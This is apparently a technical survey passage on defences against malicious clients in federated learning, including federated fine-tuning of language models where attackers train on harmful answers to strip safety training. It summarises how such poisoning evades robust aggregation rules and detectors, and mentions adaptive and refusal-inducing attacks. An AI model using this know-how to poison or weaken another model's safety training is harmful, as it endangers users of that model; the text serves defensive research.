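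### Identical and heterogeneous data compared

Li and colleagues compared cosine similarities between benign updates in four settings on the same system. Clients held either random samples of the data or very uneven shares (α = 0.1), and they sent either a single gradient from a small batch or the result of 50 training steps.

After 50 steps on random samples, benign updates pointed in almost identical directions, but they were less alike when the data was uneven. Single gradients varied widely in both cases, and many pairs had negative cosine similarity.

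This seems to contradict Charles and colleagues, who found that local training pushed updates towards right angles. Differences in the data and batches probably explain the conflicting results. Fifty steps average out much of the sampling noise, so clients with similar data move together, while clients with different data each move towards the model that best fits their own data. Charles and colleagues' clients held different data. Each of their single gradients also used all of a client's data, so it contained no batch noise, unlike those of Li and colleagues.

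Li and colleagues tested the plain mean and eight robust rules, with 5 of 20 clients malicious. The six attacks were random noise, wrong labels, sign-flipped training, Baruch and colleagues' small shifts, and reversed vectors either half as long or 100 times as long as the benign mean. One of the robust rules, their own ClippedClustering, shortens each update to at most the median length seen so far, splits the updates into two clusters by cosine similarity and averages the larger cluster. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. The last column shows the highest accuracy that any of the nine rules achieved under its worst attack.

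| Updates | Data | Benign directions | Mean, no attack | ClippedClustering, worst attack | Best rule, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | random samples | almost identical | 80 | 63 | 65 (median) |
| 50 steps | uneven | less alike | 63 | 24 | 24 (ClippedClustering) |
| Single gradient | random samples | widely scattered | 82 | 10 | 23 (geometric median) |
| Single gradient | uneven | widely scattered | 81 | 17 | 17 (ClippedClustering) |

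No rule stayed useful under all six attacks unless benign updates were nearly parallel. This fits the separability assumption, which needs benign updates to stay together. It also fits the bounded-harm claim, because the small shifts are measured in units of the benign spread and so shrink when benign updates agree. On random samples, these shifts reduced six of the nine rules to 10 percent accuracy when clients sent single gradients, but every rule stayed above 75 percent when clients sent the result of 50 steps.

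Uneven data was damaging even without attackers. With single gradients on CIFAR-10, Krum and the median reached 10 percent accuracy, no better than guessing, while the mean reached 81 percent. The trimmed mean also reached 81 percent, but this is weak evidence that it handles uneven data well. Its results without attackers on MNIST equal the mean's to two decimal places, so the server probably trimmed nothing when no client was malicious.

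Under the long reversed vectors, with 50 steps on random samples, accuracy fell to 10 percent with ordinary clustering, which has no length limit, but reached 78 percent with ClippedClustering. Shortening a vector does not change its angle, so both methods would divide the same set of updates in the same way. Ordinary clustering must therefore have let malicious updates through in some rounds, even though benign directions were almost identical. The length limit in ClippedClustering kept such mistakes from ruining the model.

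### Principal subspaces

Benign and malicious updates that overlap as a whole may still differ in particular directions. The divide-and-conquer defence described earlier uses the direction in which the current updates vary most. SpectralKrum, by Tripathi and colleagues, instead uses directions in which the model has moved before.

The server stores its last 50 aggregated updates, discards the longest and shortest, and computes the main directions in which the rest vary. These directions span a subspace with at most a few dozen dimensions. The server then projects the clients' updates onto this subspace, applies Krum's scoring to the projections and keeps several low-scoring updates. For each of these it computes the residual, the length of the part that lies outside the subspace:

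residual(x) = ‖x − (projection of x onto the subspace)‖

It removes updates whose residual is above the 98th percentile of the residuals of past aggregates, and averages the rest.

Tripathi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with very uneven data (α = 0.1), a small network and ten clients per round, two of them malicious. Two of the six attacks used knowledge of the subspace. In one, the malicious updates lay mostly inside it and had ordinary residuals, and in the other, they gradually shifted the stored history. The min-max attack here is a shift that stays within the benign variation. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the whole training run.

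| Rule | No attack | Wrong labels | Min-max | Inside the subspace | Shifting the history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpectralKrum | 44.5 | 39.0 | 48.7 | 49.7 | 47.5 |
| Multi-Krum | 51.7 | 50.4 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 47.5 |
| Divide-and-conquer variant | 51.6 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 51.1 | 49.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 55.2 | 55.8 | 51.8 | 45.2 | 53.2 |
| Geometric median | 57.8 | 57.1 | 56.4 | 39.6 | 54.7 |

SpectralKrum withstood the subspace-aware attacks, but so did Multi-Krum, which doesn't use a subspace. Using the subspace did not clearly improve on Multi-Krum under any of the six attacks. Tripathi and colleagues attribute the poor result for wrong labels to updates that stay inside the benign subspace, where the residual gives no signal. They support this with accuracy figures but do not report the residuals.

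The way the server sets the threshold may also be a problem. It uses the residuals of past aggregates, which are often averages over several clients. Averaging cancels much of the variation between clients, so a single benign update may have a much larger residual than an aggregate. If benign updates are as dissimilar as those Charles and colleagues measured, such a threshold could reject many honest clients. This would help explain why SpectralKrum did worse than Multi-Krum when there was no attack.

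### A reference update from trusted data

A server with some clean data of its own can compute an update that it knows to be honest. Cao and colleagues introduced FLTrust, the best-known defence of this kind, in 2021. In each round, the server trains the current model on its own small dataset and uses the result as a reference. Each client's update gets the weight

weight(i) = max(0, cos(xᵢ, reference))

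so an update that points away from the reference has no influence. The server also rescales every update to the length of the reference before taking the weighted average. FLTrust does not need an honest majority, because the reference does not depend on the clients.

This comparison requires a reference dataset that represents the clients. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the trusted dataset for CIFAR-10 came from the same uneven division as the clients' data. At α = 0.1 it had 382 images, 79 percent of them from one class. An honest client without that class could easily send an update that has little in common with the reference, and so be counted as unusual.

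Small cosines cause a further problem, because the weights limit the harm well only when benign updates agree closely with the reference. Suppose that benign updates have a cosine of 0.1 with the reference and that 4 of 20 clients are malicious. A malicious update with the same cosine gets the same weight, but its component at right angles to the reference is more than 99 percent as long as the whole update. If the four malicious clients choose the same perpendicular direction, they move the average by 0.2 of the reference's length in that direction, while all 20 clients together move it by only 0.1 along the reference.

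Zhang and colleagues propose FL-OA as a successor for servers that have no clean data. The server sends every client's update to an outside organisation, which holds the trusted dataset and scores the updates. Clients therefore have to trust a second party with information that secure aggregation is meant to hide.

FL-OA also compares only some of the parameters. For each parameter of an update, it adds the size of the value to its relative deviation from the typical size among clients:

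importance = |value| + | |value| − median size | / median size

The method keeps the 30 percent of parameters with the highest importance and compares only these with the reference. In a test with seven benign and three malicious clients on CIFAR-100, malicious updates had higher importance values than benign ones. However, a benign client with rare data may also have large and unusual values in the parameters that its data affects.

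Using only selected parameters helped modestly. With half of the clients malicious on CIFAR-100, using 30 percent of the parameters instead of all raised the accuracy of an 18-layer network by 1 to 4 points. In one test with a larger network, it lowered accuracy by 1 point. Most of the benefit came from changes to how clients train, which make benign updates more alike. Without these changes, accuracy under random noise fell from 43 to 33 percent when clients had similar data, and from 39 to 29 percent when the data was very uneven across clients.

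The main comparison used three attacks, with 50 of the 100 clients malicious. The first replaced updates with Gaussian noise. The second, Neurotoxin, left some parameters unchanged and concentrated on the rest. The third reversed the signs of half the parameters. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 for clients with similar data. The comparison includes AlignIns, which also appeared in the backdoor tests, and FLgym, which can readmit clients that it wrongly filtered out.

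| Defence | No attack | Gaussian noise | Neurotoxin | Half the signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 81.5 | 49.9 | 73.2 | 67.5 |
| AlignIns | 82.9 | 70.9 | 66.4 | 66.7 |
| FLgym | 81.2 | 66.1 | 68.6 | 68.1 |
| FL-OA | 85.8 | 73.6 | 76.3 | 73.9 |

FL-OA had the highest accuracy in every column, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it can't be compared directly with the other defences because it changes local training. Its accuracy was already higher without an attack. Under Gaussian noise, FL-OA and AlignIns both lost 12 points.

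FLTrust lost 32 points under Gaussian noise, which is puzzling. In a network of this size, a random vector's cosine with the reference should be very close to zero, so FLTrust should give noise almost no weight. Either honest updates scored nearly as low, or the noise was not centred on zero and so had a consistent direction.

Trusted data was most useful when malicious clients were in the majority. With 70 percent of clients malicious and half the signs reversed, FL-OA reached 67 percent on similar data, compared with 20 percent for the same training method with plain averaging. On very uneven data, it reached 61 percent, compared with 16 percent.

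The auditing also removed honest clients. Zhang and colleagues write that, on very uneven data with no attackers, FL-OA did better than plain averaging because it removed devices whose updates deviated from the majority. Their table shows no improvement in final accuracy, which on CIFAR-10 was 79.5 percent with the audit and 79.6 percent without it. Their convergence theorem assumes that the trusted dataset and all the clients' datasets come from the same distribution, so it does not cover this case.

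### Results that depend on the attack

None of the three attacks on FL-OA was designed to evade its importance measure or its reference. The results show that some malicious updates look different by these criteria, but they don't rule out that an attacker who knows the criteria could make malicious updates look benign.

Even among attacks that are not tailored to the defence, the ranking of defences depends on the attack. With half of the clients malicious, AlignIns beat FLTrust by 21 points under Gaussian noise but lost to it by 7 points under Neurotoxin. When clients held random samples of CIFAR-10 and sent single gradients, ClippedClustering kept 74 to 81 percent accuracy under five of the six attacks but fell to 10 percent under the sixth. An experimenter who ran only the first five would have concluded that malicious updates were separable in this setting.

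Li and colleagues also tested ClippedClustering against an attacker who knew the rule and could see all the benign updates. The attacker kept the malicious updates just similar enough to the larger benign cluster for the rule to include them, and otherwise pointed them as far from the benign mean as possible. The largest possible angle depended on the average cosine between the two clusters that the benign updates form on their own. The attacker could point the malicious updates about 26 degrees from the centre of the larger cluster when that cosine was 0.9, and about 84 degrees when it was 0.1.

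Training tolerated more malicious clients when the benign updates were more similar to each other. When each update came from 50 steps on random samples of MNIST, training converged at every malicious fraction tested. With single gradients on random samples, the rule tolerated 15 percent malicious clients with little loss, but training became unstable above 25 percent. With single gradients on uneven data, training diverged at 15 percent.

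A measured gap between benign and malicious updates is specific to the attack that produced the malicious ones. Measurements of benign updates alone are more general, because they indicate how much room a defence leaves for untried attacks.

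## Federated fine-tuning of language models

Organisations can fine-tune a language model together without sharing their text. A malicious client can undo the model's safety training just by training on harmful answers, and its update may look benign. In a 2024 test, Krum, the trimmed mean and four other robust aggregation rules did little to stop this. A later classifier, trained on labelled benign and malicious updates, detected nearly every attacker, but its developers tested it only on the kinds of harmful data they had used to train it.

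### Instruction tuning with adapters

A language model that has only been pre-trained continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Instruction tuning trains it further on pairs of instructions and good responses. Some pairs may match a dangerous request with a refusal, which is one way developers make a model safe. In federated instruction tuning, each client trains on its own pairs and sends the resulting update to the server.

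Sending all the parameters of a large model in every round would be slow, so clients usually train a low-rank adapter (LoRA). For a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns, the client leaves W unchanged and learns a correction:

new W = W + B · A

Here B has m rows and k columns, A has k rows and n columns, and k is small. The correction takes k(m + n) numbers instead of mn. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and k = 32, that is 1/64 as many. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that such an adapter has 16.8 million parameters for Llama 2, a model with 6.7 billion. The clients and server exchange only the adapter's parameters, as *ProtegoFed* (2026) describes.

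An adapter is a vector, so a server can apply Krum or the trimmed mean to it as before. The vector is still long, with more than three times as many coordinates as the next-word model described earlier.

### Harmful answers in ordinary-looking updates

*Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to describe a safety attack on this kind of training. The malicious clients train normally, but on data that pairs harmful requests with answers that comply. They do not try to disguise their updates.

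In the conference version of the paper, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue that malicious updates are harder to recognise when they teach harmful answers than when they teach wrong labels. If benign clients train a model to call a cat a cat and malicious clients train it to call a cat a dog, their updates conflict. Harmful answers cause much less conflict. A benign client teaches the model to answer a question about sandwiches directly and in detail, and a malicious client teaches it to answer a dangerous question in the same way, so both updates make the model more inclined to follow instructions. Ye and colleagues conclude that a server can hardly distinguish the clients by their parameters alone.

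Benign clients' data may also contain little that contradicts the harmful answers. If it includes few dangerous requests, training on it rarely teaches the model to refuse them. Backdoors on rare inputs benefit in the same way, because benign clients' data seldom includes those inputs.

Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 with ten clients, three of them malicious, for 100 rounds. Each client held 500 examples, and the server selected three clients per round. The benign clients trained on conversations between people and chatbots, from either LMSYS-Chat or WildChat. The malicious clients trained on unsafe answers from either BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, or MaliciousGen, which Ye and colleagues generated with another language model.

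The table gives the percentage of responses to a benchmark of harmful requests that MD-Judge, a language model trained for this purpose, rated safe. The Residual rule reweights clients by their deviation from a regression line. The last row shows a repair described below.

| Rule | LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | LMSYS-Chat, MaliciousGen | WildChat, BeaverTails | WildChat, MaliciousGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
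| Mean, no attack | 66.2 | 66.2 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| Mean | 26.0 | 11.4 | 12.3 | 5.8 |
| Median | 23.9 | 13.7 | 10.6 | 10.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 26.4 | 9.6 | 14.0 | 6.0 |
| Krum | 27.9 | 16.7 | 9.4 | 7.9 |
| Divide-and-conquer | 25.4 | 12.1 | 7.1 | 9.0 |
| FoolsGold | 25.0 | 12.1 | 11.0 | 6.4 |
| Residual | 23.7 | 10.2 | 10.8 | 6.2 |
| Mean, then repair | 84.2 | 83.1 | 82.1 | 72.5 |

No robust rule beat the mean by more than 5.4 points, and many did worse. A cruder measure, which searches the responses for typical refusal phrases, makes the rules look somewhat better. On that measure, divide-and-conquer raised safety from 31 to 46 percent with WildChat and MaliciousGen, but the model scored 79 percent without an attack.

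The test was difficult for these rules because so few clients took part in each round. When a server draws three clients from ten and three of the ten are malicious, malicious clients are the majority in 18 percent of rounds. Krum's theorem requires at least five clients to tolerate one attacker, so it does not cover any three-client round that includes a malicious client. But raising the total to 50 or 100 clients with the same malicious share did not help much, and Krum and divide-and-conquer still scored only 11 to 15 percent.

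Ye and colleagues also compared the updates directly, in a test with two clients for each of three benign datasets and four malicious clients. The cosine similarities between their updates in round 100 showed no separate cluster of malicious clients. Krum gave zero weight to two benign clients, and none of the four rules examined identified all the attackers. This is evidence against separability by angle, but it comes from a single round at the end of training. Later work suggests that malicious adapters are easier to recognise in early rounds.

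### Repairing the model after aggregation

Ye and colleagues therefore propose to repair the finished model rather than intervene on the updates. The server fine-tunes the aggregated adapter for 500 steps on 1,000 examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals and ordinary requests with helpful answers. The examples can come from an existing dataset, another language model or the model under repair. In the experiment with LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, the safety score rose from 26 percent to 44 percent with the existing dataset, 84 percent with the other model's examples and 73 percent with the model's own.

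When the repair used examples from another language model, the repaired model was safer than one trained without attackers. The repair must therefore have both undone the attack and added safety training that the benign clients' conversations lacked. It reduced general helpfulness only slightly, with the largest drop in the four settings being from 4.40 to 4.13 on a ten-point scale.

Unlike the robust rules, the repair is compatible with secure aggregation, because the server needs no access to individual updates. But the server's operator has to know what kind of behaviour to correct. Refusing dangerous requests is an obvious target, whereas a false claim about one company, planted by a malicious client, would probably survive.

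A similar repair did more harm to specialised models. In *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Li, Ngai and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned four models on mathematics or medical questions while some clients trained on harmful answers. The attacks succeeded up to 80 percent of the time, although clients trained less than 1 percent of the parameters. Further safety training after aggregation cut this to below 10 percent but substantially reduced accuracy on the task. Even the robust aggregation rules divide-and-conquer and ClippedClustering gave weak protection when clients' data was highly heterogeneous.

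### A classifier trained on labelled updates

*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about adapters. It reports that benign and malicious updates differ enough for a simple linear classifier, or probe, to separate them.

The server trains the probe before federated training starts. It simulates clients that train on benign or harmful data and records how the B matrices in the model's first layer change. It joins these changes into one vector, scales the vector to length 1 so that only its direction matters, and fits a logistic regression:

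probability of being malicious = σ(a · x + c)

Here x is the scaled vector, a and c are the learned weights and offset, and σ is the function that turns any number into a probability. During federated training, the server computes this probability for each client and reduces the weight of suspicious clients. If the average client weight in a round is very low, the server skips the round.

Tao and colleagues tested three versions:

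- The step-level version classifies the adapter after each local training step and keeps a running count for each client.
- The client-level version classifies only the final adapter and averages the resulting weights over rounds.
- The shadow-level version has each client train a second adapter that never enters the shared model. Because this adapter does not change with the shared model, the probe stays accurate in later rounds.

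In the shadow-level version, a client's weight is (1 − ρ)⁷, where ρ is the share of its steps that the probe flags. A client with half its steps flagged keeps less than 1 percent of its normal weight.

The experiments used the same four datasets as Ye and colleagues, with ten clients and three selected per round. With three malicious clients and Llama 3.1, the step-level version flagged 98 to 100 percent of malicious steps and 5 to 12 percent of benign ones. The client-level version flagged every malicious update and 2.5 to 7.5 percent of benign ones. The shadow-level version had no errors. These rates come from a small sample. The client-level percentages are consistent with a run of 20 rounds, in which the server would have received 40 benign updates from only seven clients.

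The next table gives MD-Judge's safety scores for two models, again in percent, with three of ten clients malicious. The malicious clients used BeaverTails.

| Rule | Llama, LMSYS-Chat | Llama, WildChat | Qwen, LMSYS-Chat | Qwen, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, no attack | 75.8 | 53.9 | 96.2 | 95.0 |
| Mean | 14.8 | 7.9 | 44.2 | 37.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 11.4 | 6.0 | 43.5 | 43.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 20.6 | 4.4 | 59.0 | 61.0 |
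| Divide-and-conquer | 16.9 | 6.4 | 67.1 | 64.6 |
| FLAME | 18.5 | 6.0 | 61.2 | 62.3 |
| Client-level probe | 66.0 | 54.8 | 56.7 | 75.8 |
| Shadow-level probe | 77.1 | 51.4 | 96.9 | 96.0 |

On Llama, the results for the robust rules agree with those of Ye and colleagues. On Qwen, several of these rules recovered a good part of the lost safety, and with LMSYS-Chat, divide-and-conquer beat the client-level probe. Rules that compare clients can therefore sometimes distinguish harmful updates, possibly because the Qwen model refused almost all harmful requests after benign training. A malicious client would have had to reverse this established behaviour, which may have made its update more distinctive.

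The probe doesn't need an honest majority because it never compares clients with one another. In a test using Llama and LMSYS-Chat, with half the clients malicious, the shadow-level version kept safety at 75 percent, compared with 8 percent for the mean.

### Distance and direction

The findings of Ye and colleagues and of Tao and colleagues are compatible because a robust rule and a trained probe measure different properties of an update. The robust rule, Krum, measures how far the update lies from the others, while the probe measures how far it points in a specific direction learned from labelled examples.

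Suppose each update contains random noise of length 10, spread evenly over 40,000 coordinates, and harmful training adds a shift of length 1 in a fixed direction. Two benign updates are typically 14.14 apart, and a benign and a malicious one 14.18. This difference is smaller than the normal variation between pairs, about 0.05. But along the direction of the shift, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.05, so the shift is 20 standard deviations long. The server can therefore recognise the attacker easily if the direction is known, but has almost no chance of doing so from distances alone.

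Divide-and-conquer tries to find such a direction without labels, from the variation among the current round's updates. With three clients per round, it has only three updates to use. Simulated training gives the probe many more examples, each labeled as malicious or benign.

The probe's accuracy therefore depends on how well the simulation matches the real attack. Tao and colleagues removed the examples that clients would later use, so the probe was not tested on its own training data. But the probe's training data came from the same datasets as the clients' data, and the simulated clients used the same training settings as the clients in the test. In each test, all benign clients drew from one collection of chatbot conversations and all malicious clients from another source, so the probe may have learned to detect style or format as well as harmfulness. A good check would be to test the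 probe on a benign client that trains on the safe answers in BeaverTails, or on one whose examples are all about medicine.

The small false-alarm rates therefore don't show how the probe would treat honest clients with unusual data. Ye and colleagues compared updates from a more varied group, with three benign datasets, but they didn't apply a trained classifier, and nobody has yet combined the two tests.

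Tao and colleagues also acknowledge practical limits. Clients must start from the same random adapter values as the simulation, probably because changes in B depend on the values in A. A probe trained for one model may work poorly on another. The step-level and client-level versions become less precise as training changes the shared model, so the server fixes each client's weight after 20 rounds. The shadow-level version avoids this problem but doubles the adapter's parameters and reported memory use. It also relies on each client to train the second adapter on the same data as the first, which the server cannot check.

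### Statistics from normalisation layers

A server without labelled attacks can still limit its comparison of updates to the parameters where malicious training is likely to show. *FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses the normalisation layers, which rescale the values passed between parts of a language model. These layers hold a small share of the parameters but occur throughout the model.

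The server first computes how each client changed these parameters and stores the latest result for every client it has seen. Once it has results from half of the 200 clients, it starts screening. For each parameter it takes the median of the stored changes and their median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance from that median. It then rescales each current client's change:

z = (client's change − median) / MAD

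Next, the server checks whether one or two bell-shaped clusters better describe the current clients, with a penalty for the added complexity of two. If one is enough, it keeps every client. Otherwise, it keeps the cluster closer to the stored medians and averages the full updates of those clients. FedLNS still assumes that malicious updates lie further from most other updates, but it applies this assumption to fewer parameters and compares clients across rounds.

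In these experiments, unlike those on adapters, clients trained small models from scratch instead of fine-tuning a capable one, and the attack replaced every word or word fragment the model was supposed to predict with a random one. Training on random targets conflicts with benign training far more than training on fluent harmful answers does, so success against this attack does not contradict Ye and colleagues' argument.

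The table gives perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the correct text, so lower is better. In the uneven-data setting, each client held two continuous stretches of the training text. The three models follow the designs of GPT, BERT and LLaMA.

| Model | Data | Mean, no attack | FedLNS, no attack | Mean, 40% malicious | Multi-Krum, 40% malicious | FedLNS, 40% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
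| GPT-style | random samples | 1,243 | 1,247 | 1,591 | 1,450 | 1,282 |
| GPT-style | uneven | 1,211 | 1,226 | 1,596 | 1,580 | 1,287 |
| BERT-style | random samples | 660 | 664 | 795 | 726 | 698 |
| BERT-style | uneven | 576 | 644 | 732 | 804 | 658 |
| LLaMA-style | random samples | 213 | 213 | 287 | 229 | 217 |
| LLaMA-style | uneven | 215 | 216 | 289 | 233 | 220 |

With 40 percent of clients malicious, FedLNS had the lowest perplexity of the seven methods in every row. Its advantage on the BERT-style model with uneven data is uncertain, because the three runs varied by more than the gap to the mean. All these models also predicted text poorly. A perplexity of 1,282 means the model's predictions were as uncertain as an even choice among 1,282 options.

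Even without an attack, FedLNS raised perplexity by 12 percent compared with the mean on the BERT-style model with uneven data. Li and colleagues judged FedLNS by the quality of the model, not by how many benign clients it rejected, but some rejections can be inferred from their test of a version that always splits the clients into two clusters. With no malicious clients and random samples, the two versions had identical perplexities to two decimal places on all three models, so the normal version probably also split the clients in nearly every round and discarded some benign ones each time. Discarding them is fairly harmless when samples are random, since the remaining clients hold similar data.

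Their convergence analysis includes this cost. If μ is the weight of the malicious clients that pass the filter, the error in the direction of the averaged update is at most

(1 − μ) · χ + 2Gμ + (drift during local training)

where G limits the length of the gradients and χ measures how badly the remaining benign clients represent all of them. A filter can lower μ by rejecting more clients and raise χ in the process. The theorem does not guarantee that FedLNS keeps either one small.

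### Unfamiliar and adaptive attacks

None of these defences has been tested against an attacker who knows how it works. Tao and colleagues also did not test the probe on a kind of harmful data missing from its training. Li and colleagues exclude attackers who make their normalisation-layer changes resemble benign ones and those who return under new identities.

Other researchers have developed subtler attacks on adapters. In *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) show that A and B matrices that each look benign can multiply into a harmful correction that standard anomaly detectors miss. The probe uses only the first layer's B matrices, so its results provide little evidence about this attack. In *Graph Representation-based Model Poisoning on Federated Large Language Models*, Cai, Dong and colleagues (2025) describe attacks that imitate the relationships between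 benign updates. They consider existing defences inadequate against adaptive attackers, particularly when clients hold different kinds of text.

Attackers can also try to make a model refuse requests rather than comply with harmful ones. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), malicious clients trained a shared Llama 2 model to refuse questions on a chosen topic, and refusals became more frequent as the share of malicious clients grew. A probe trained to recognise harmful answers might well miss these updates, because refusals are a normal part of safety training.

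Some evidence supports FoolsGold's premise that malicious clients are too alike. In backdoor tests, Chen and colleagues found that malicious adapters were more alike than benign ones. Their defence had an average detection accuracy of 95.5 percent and wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of benign clients, though the data were only mildly heterogeneous. The malicious clients shared a backdoor, which may explain why they formed a recognisable group while those in Ye and colleagues' comparison did not.

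*ProtegoFed* looks for poisoned examples in the training data instead of sorting clients into benign and malicious. This can help when an honest client has unknowingly collected poisoned text, but it depends on clients cooperating. *IndexGuard* (2026) describes reliable defences for federated adapters as still largely an open problem.

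## Benchmarks and evidence from deployed systems

Most tests of robust aggregation make about a fifth of the clients malicious, which in a federation of a billion phones would be 200 million devices. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) puts the realistic share at 0.1 percent or less. It finds that at this level, simply limiting the norm of each update protects overall accuracy as well as rules that need more computation. This is the strongest practical reason to worry less about whether malicious updates can be told apart from benign ones. It applies less well to backdoors and to federations with few members, and the evidence comes from simulations and cost estimates, not records from deployed systems.

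### Usual test conditions

In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) reviewed 50 papers on defences. About 30 percent tested only on MNIST, half gave clients random samples of the same data, and 40 percent relied on simple attacks such as random noise or wrong labels. Only 24 percent simulated a large federation in which few clients take part in each round, and 4 percent reported how well the model worked for individual clients. The papers commonly tested with 20 percent of clients malicious.

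As earlier sections showed, random samples and large noise both make malicious updates easy to separate. *Not All Edges are Equally Robust* (2025), which proposes an attack, uses random samples in its main tests on the grounds that such data is the hardest to poison. Random samples are therefore an easy test for a defence.

Tests on MNIST can also miss a weakness. When Khan and colleagues made 20 percent of clients malicious, an attack fitted to the trimmed mean lowered its accuracy by a point or two on MNIST but by as much as 50 percent on CIFAR-10. In Al-Masri's tests of small shifts, the median likewise scored 1.4 points below the plain mean on MNIST but 12 points below it on CIFAR-100.

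Two ways of dividing data unevenly among clients can give different results. Fang and colleagues' scheme groups honest clients with similar data, whereas a Dirichlet division gives each client its own mix of classes. When Khan and colleagues compared the two on Fashion-MNIST, making the data more uneven lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy under attack from 84 to 75 percent with the grouped division and from 80 to 59 percent with the Dirichlet division. Without an attack, accuracy fell by only 5 and 2 points, respectively.

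Khan and colleagues' clearest evidence on separability comes from FLDetector, a defence that predicts each client's next update from its past ones and removes clients that deviate from the prediction. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST it made no mistakes. On FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters divided by writer, it missed every malicious client. The researchers explain that real writers' updates lie further apart, so a malicious update can fall among them. They also designed an attack that stays close to FLDetector's predictions, and FLDetector missed at least some malicious clients in every setting but one.

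### Rankings on uneven data

In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, FLPoison, and used it to test 17 defences against 15 attacks. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 when clients send single gradients, averaged over the eight attacks that target overall accuracy. The uneven data is split among clients using a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.5.

| Defence | Random samples | Uneven data | Change |
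|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 57.4 | 51.1 | −6.3 |
| Length limit | 65.8 | 63.5 | −2.3 |
| Geometric median | 66.7 | 63.4 | −3.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 62.6 | 56.1 | −6.5 |
| Median | 71.4 | 61.0 | −10.4 |
| Krum | 65.8 | 43.9 | −21.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.1 | 46.0 | −21.1 |
| Divide-and-conquer | 75.2 | 52.3 | −22.9 |
| FLAME | 74.6 | 51.7 | −22.9 |
| FLTrust | 75.4 | 69.3 | −6.1 |

Of the 16 defences with results, 14 beat the plain mean on random samples, but only 8 did on uneven data. Krum, Multi-Krum, divide-and-conquer and FLAME, which discard whole clients, each lost more than 20 points. The length limit, which discards no clients, rose from the middle of the ranking to second place, behind FLTrust, which uses trusted data. Filters that misclassify unusual honest clients as attackers would produce this pattern, although averages cannot show which clients the filters removed.

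The pattern was weaker when clients took several training steps before sending an update, because the extra steps average out some of the sampling noise. Divide-and-conquer then lost only 1.1 points on uneven data and Multi-Krum lost 2.1, while Krum still lost 16.

Uneven data also changed which attacks did the most harm. The next table gives accuracy on MNIST, averaged over the defences, again with single gradients.

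| Attack | Random samples | Uneven data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9 | 93.7 |
| Random noise | 58.0 | 66.2 |
| Sign-flipped update | 51.5 | 42.3 |
| Baruch and colleagues' small shift | 88.7 | 31.6 |
| Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's distance-limited attack | 87.2 | 27.6 |

The last two attacks stay within the spread of the honest updates. They caused a drop of less than 10 points when that spread was small and more than 60 when it was large, as the theory in earlier sections predicts. Random noise does not depend on the spread in this way, and its effect shrank as the spread grew.

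On CIFAR-10, by contrast, random noise was the most damaging of the eight attacks on average, and the small shift lowered accuracy by only about one point. Zhang and colleagues explain that the standard formula made the shift too small on this dataset, so this version of the attack is an easy test for a defence. The average for noise also combines results for aggregation rules that block it with results for rules that a few long vectors can ruin.

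A common benchmark can also understate how well a defence works. In FLPoison, Krum with bucketing scored below Krum alone in every setting, whereas Karimireddy et al. and Allouah et al. had found the reverse. The buckets may have been too large for the share of malicious clients.

In *A Comparative Study of Federated Learning Aggregation Strategies*, Makris, Dousis and colleagues (2026) also found that no single ranking holds everywhere, because the effectiveness of aggregation methods varied with the dataset and how the data were divided among clients. In their survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems*, Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to publish the exact division of data, measure how heterogeneous it is, and report differences between clients as well as average accuracy.

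### Malicious shares in production

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, estimated the cost of attacking a real federation of phones. To send arbitrary updates, an attacker must control the software on each device. At roughly $25 per phone, controlling 0.01 percent of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, and 20 percent would cost $5 billion. The attacker would also have to evade malware detection and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. Someone with that much control over phones could earn more from bank fraud or stolen passwords. An insider at the app's developer might control a double-digit percentage of the phones, but could probably also take over the server, and no aggregation rule protects against a compromised server.

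One estimate puts the practical limit on compromised clients at about 0.01 percent for attackers who control the software and 0.1 percent for those who can only corrupt the training data. These figures come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from counts of compromised devices.

The table shows their results for the plain mean, in percent accuracy.

| Dataset | Clients | No attack | Corrupted data, 0.1% malicious | Arbitrary updates, 0.01% malicious |
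|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

Shejwalkar and colleagues are generous in concluding that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice, since a model that uses it loses 9 or 10 points when one client in 10,000 is malicious. Their results for robust rules are more convincing. With a length limit, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, no attack caused a loss of more than 1 point at these shares, and the same was true in most settings when 1 percent of clients were malicious. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1 percent of clients malicious, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean lost nothing and the length limit lost less than 5 percent.

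The length limit also needs much less computation. With 5,000 clients in a round, Multi-Krum compares about 12.5 million pairs of updates, while a length limit checks each of the 5,000 updates once. When there were no attackers, the length limit did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10, while Krum reached only 46.9 percent, 40 points below the mean.

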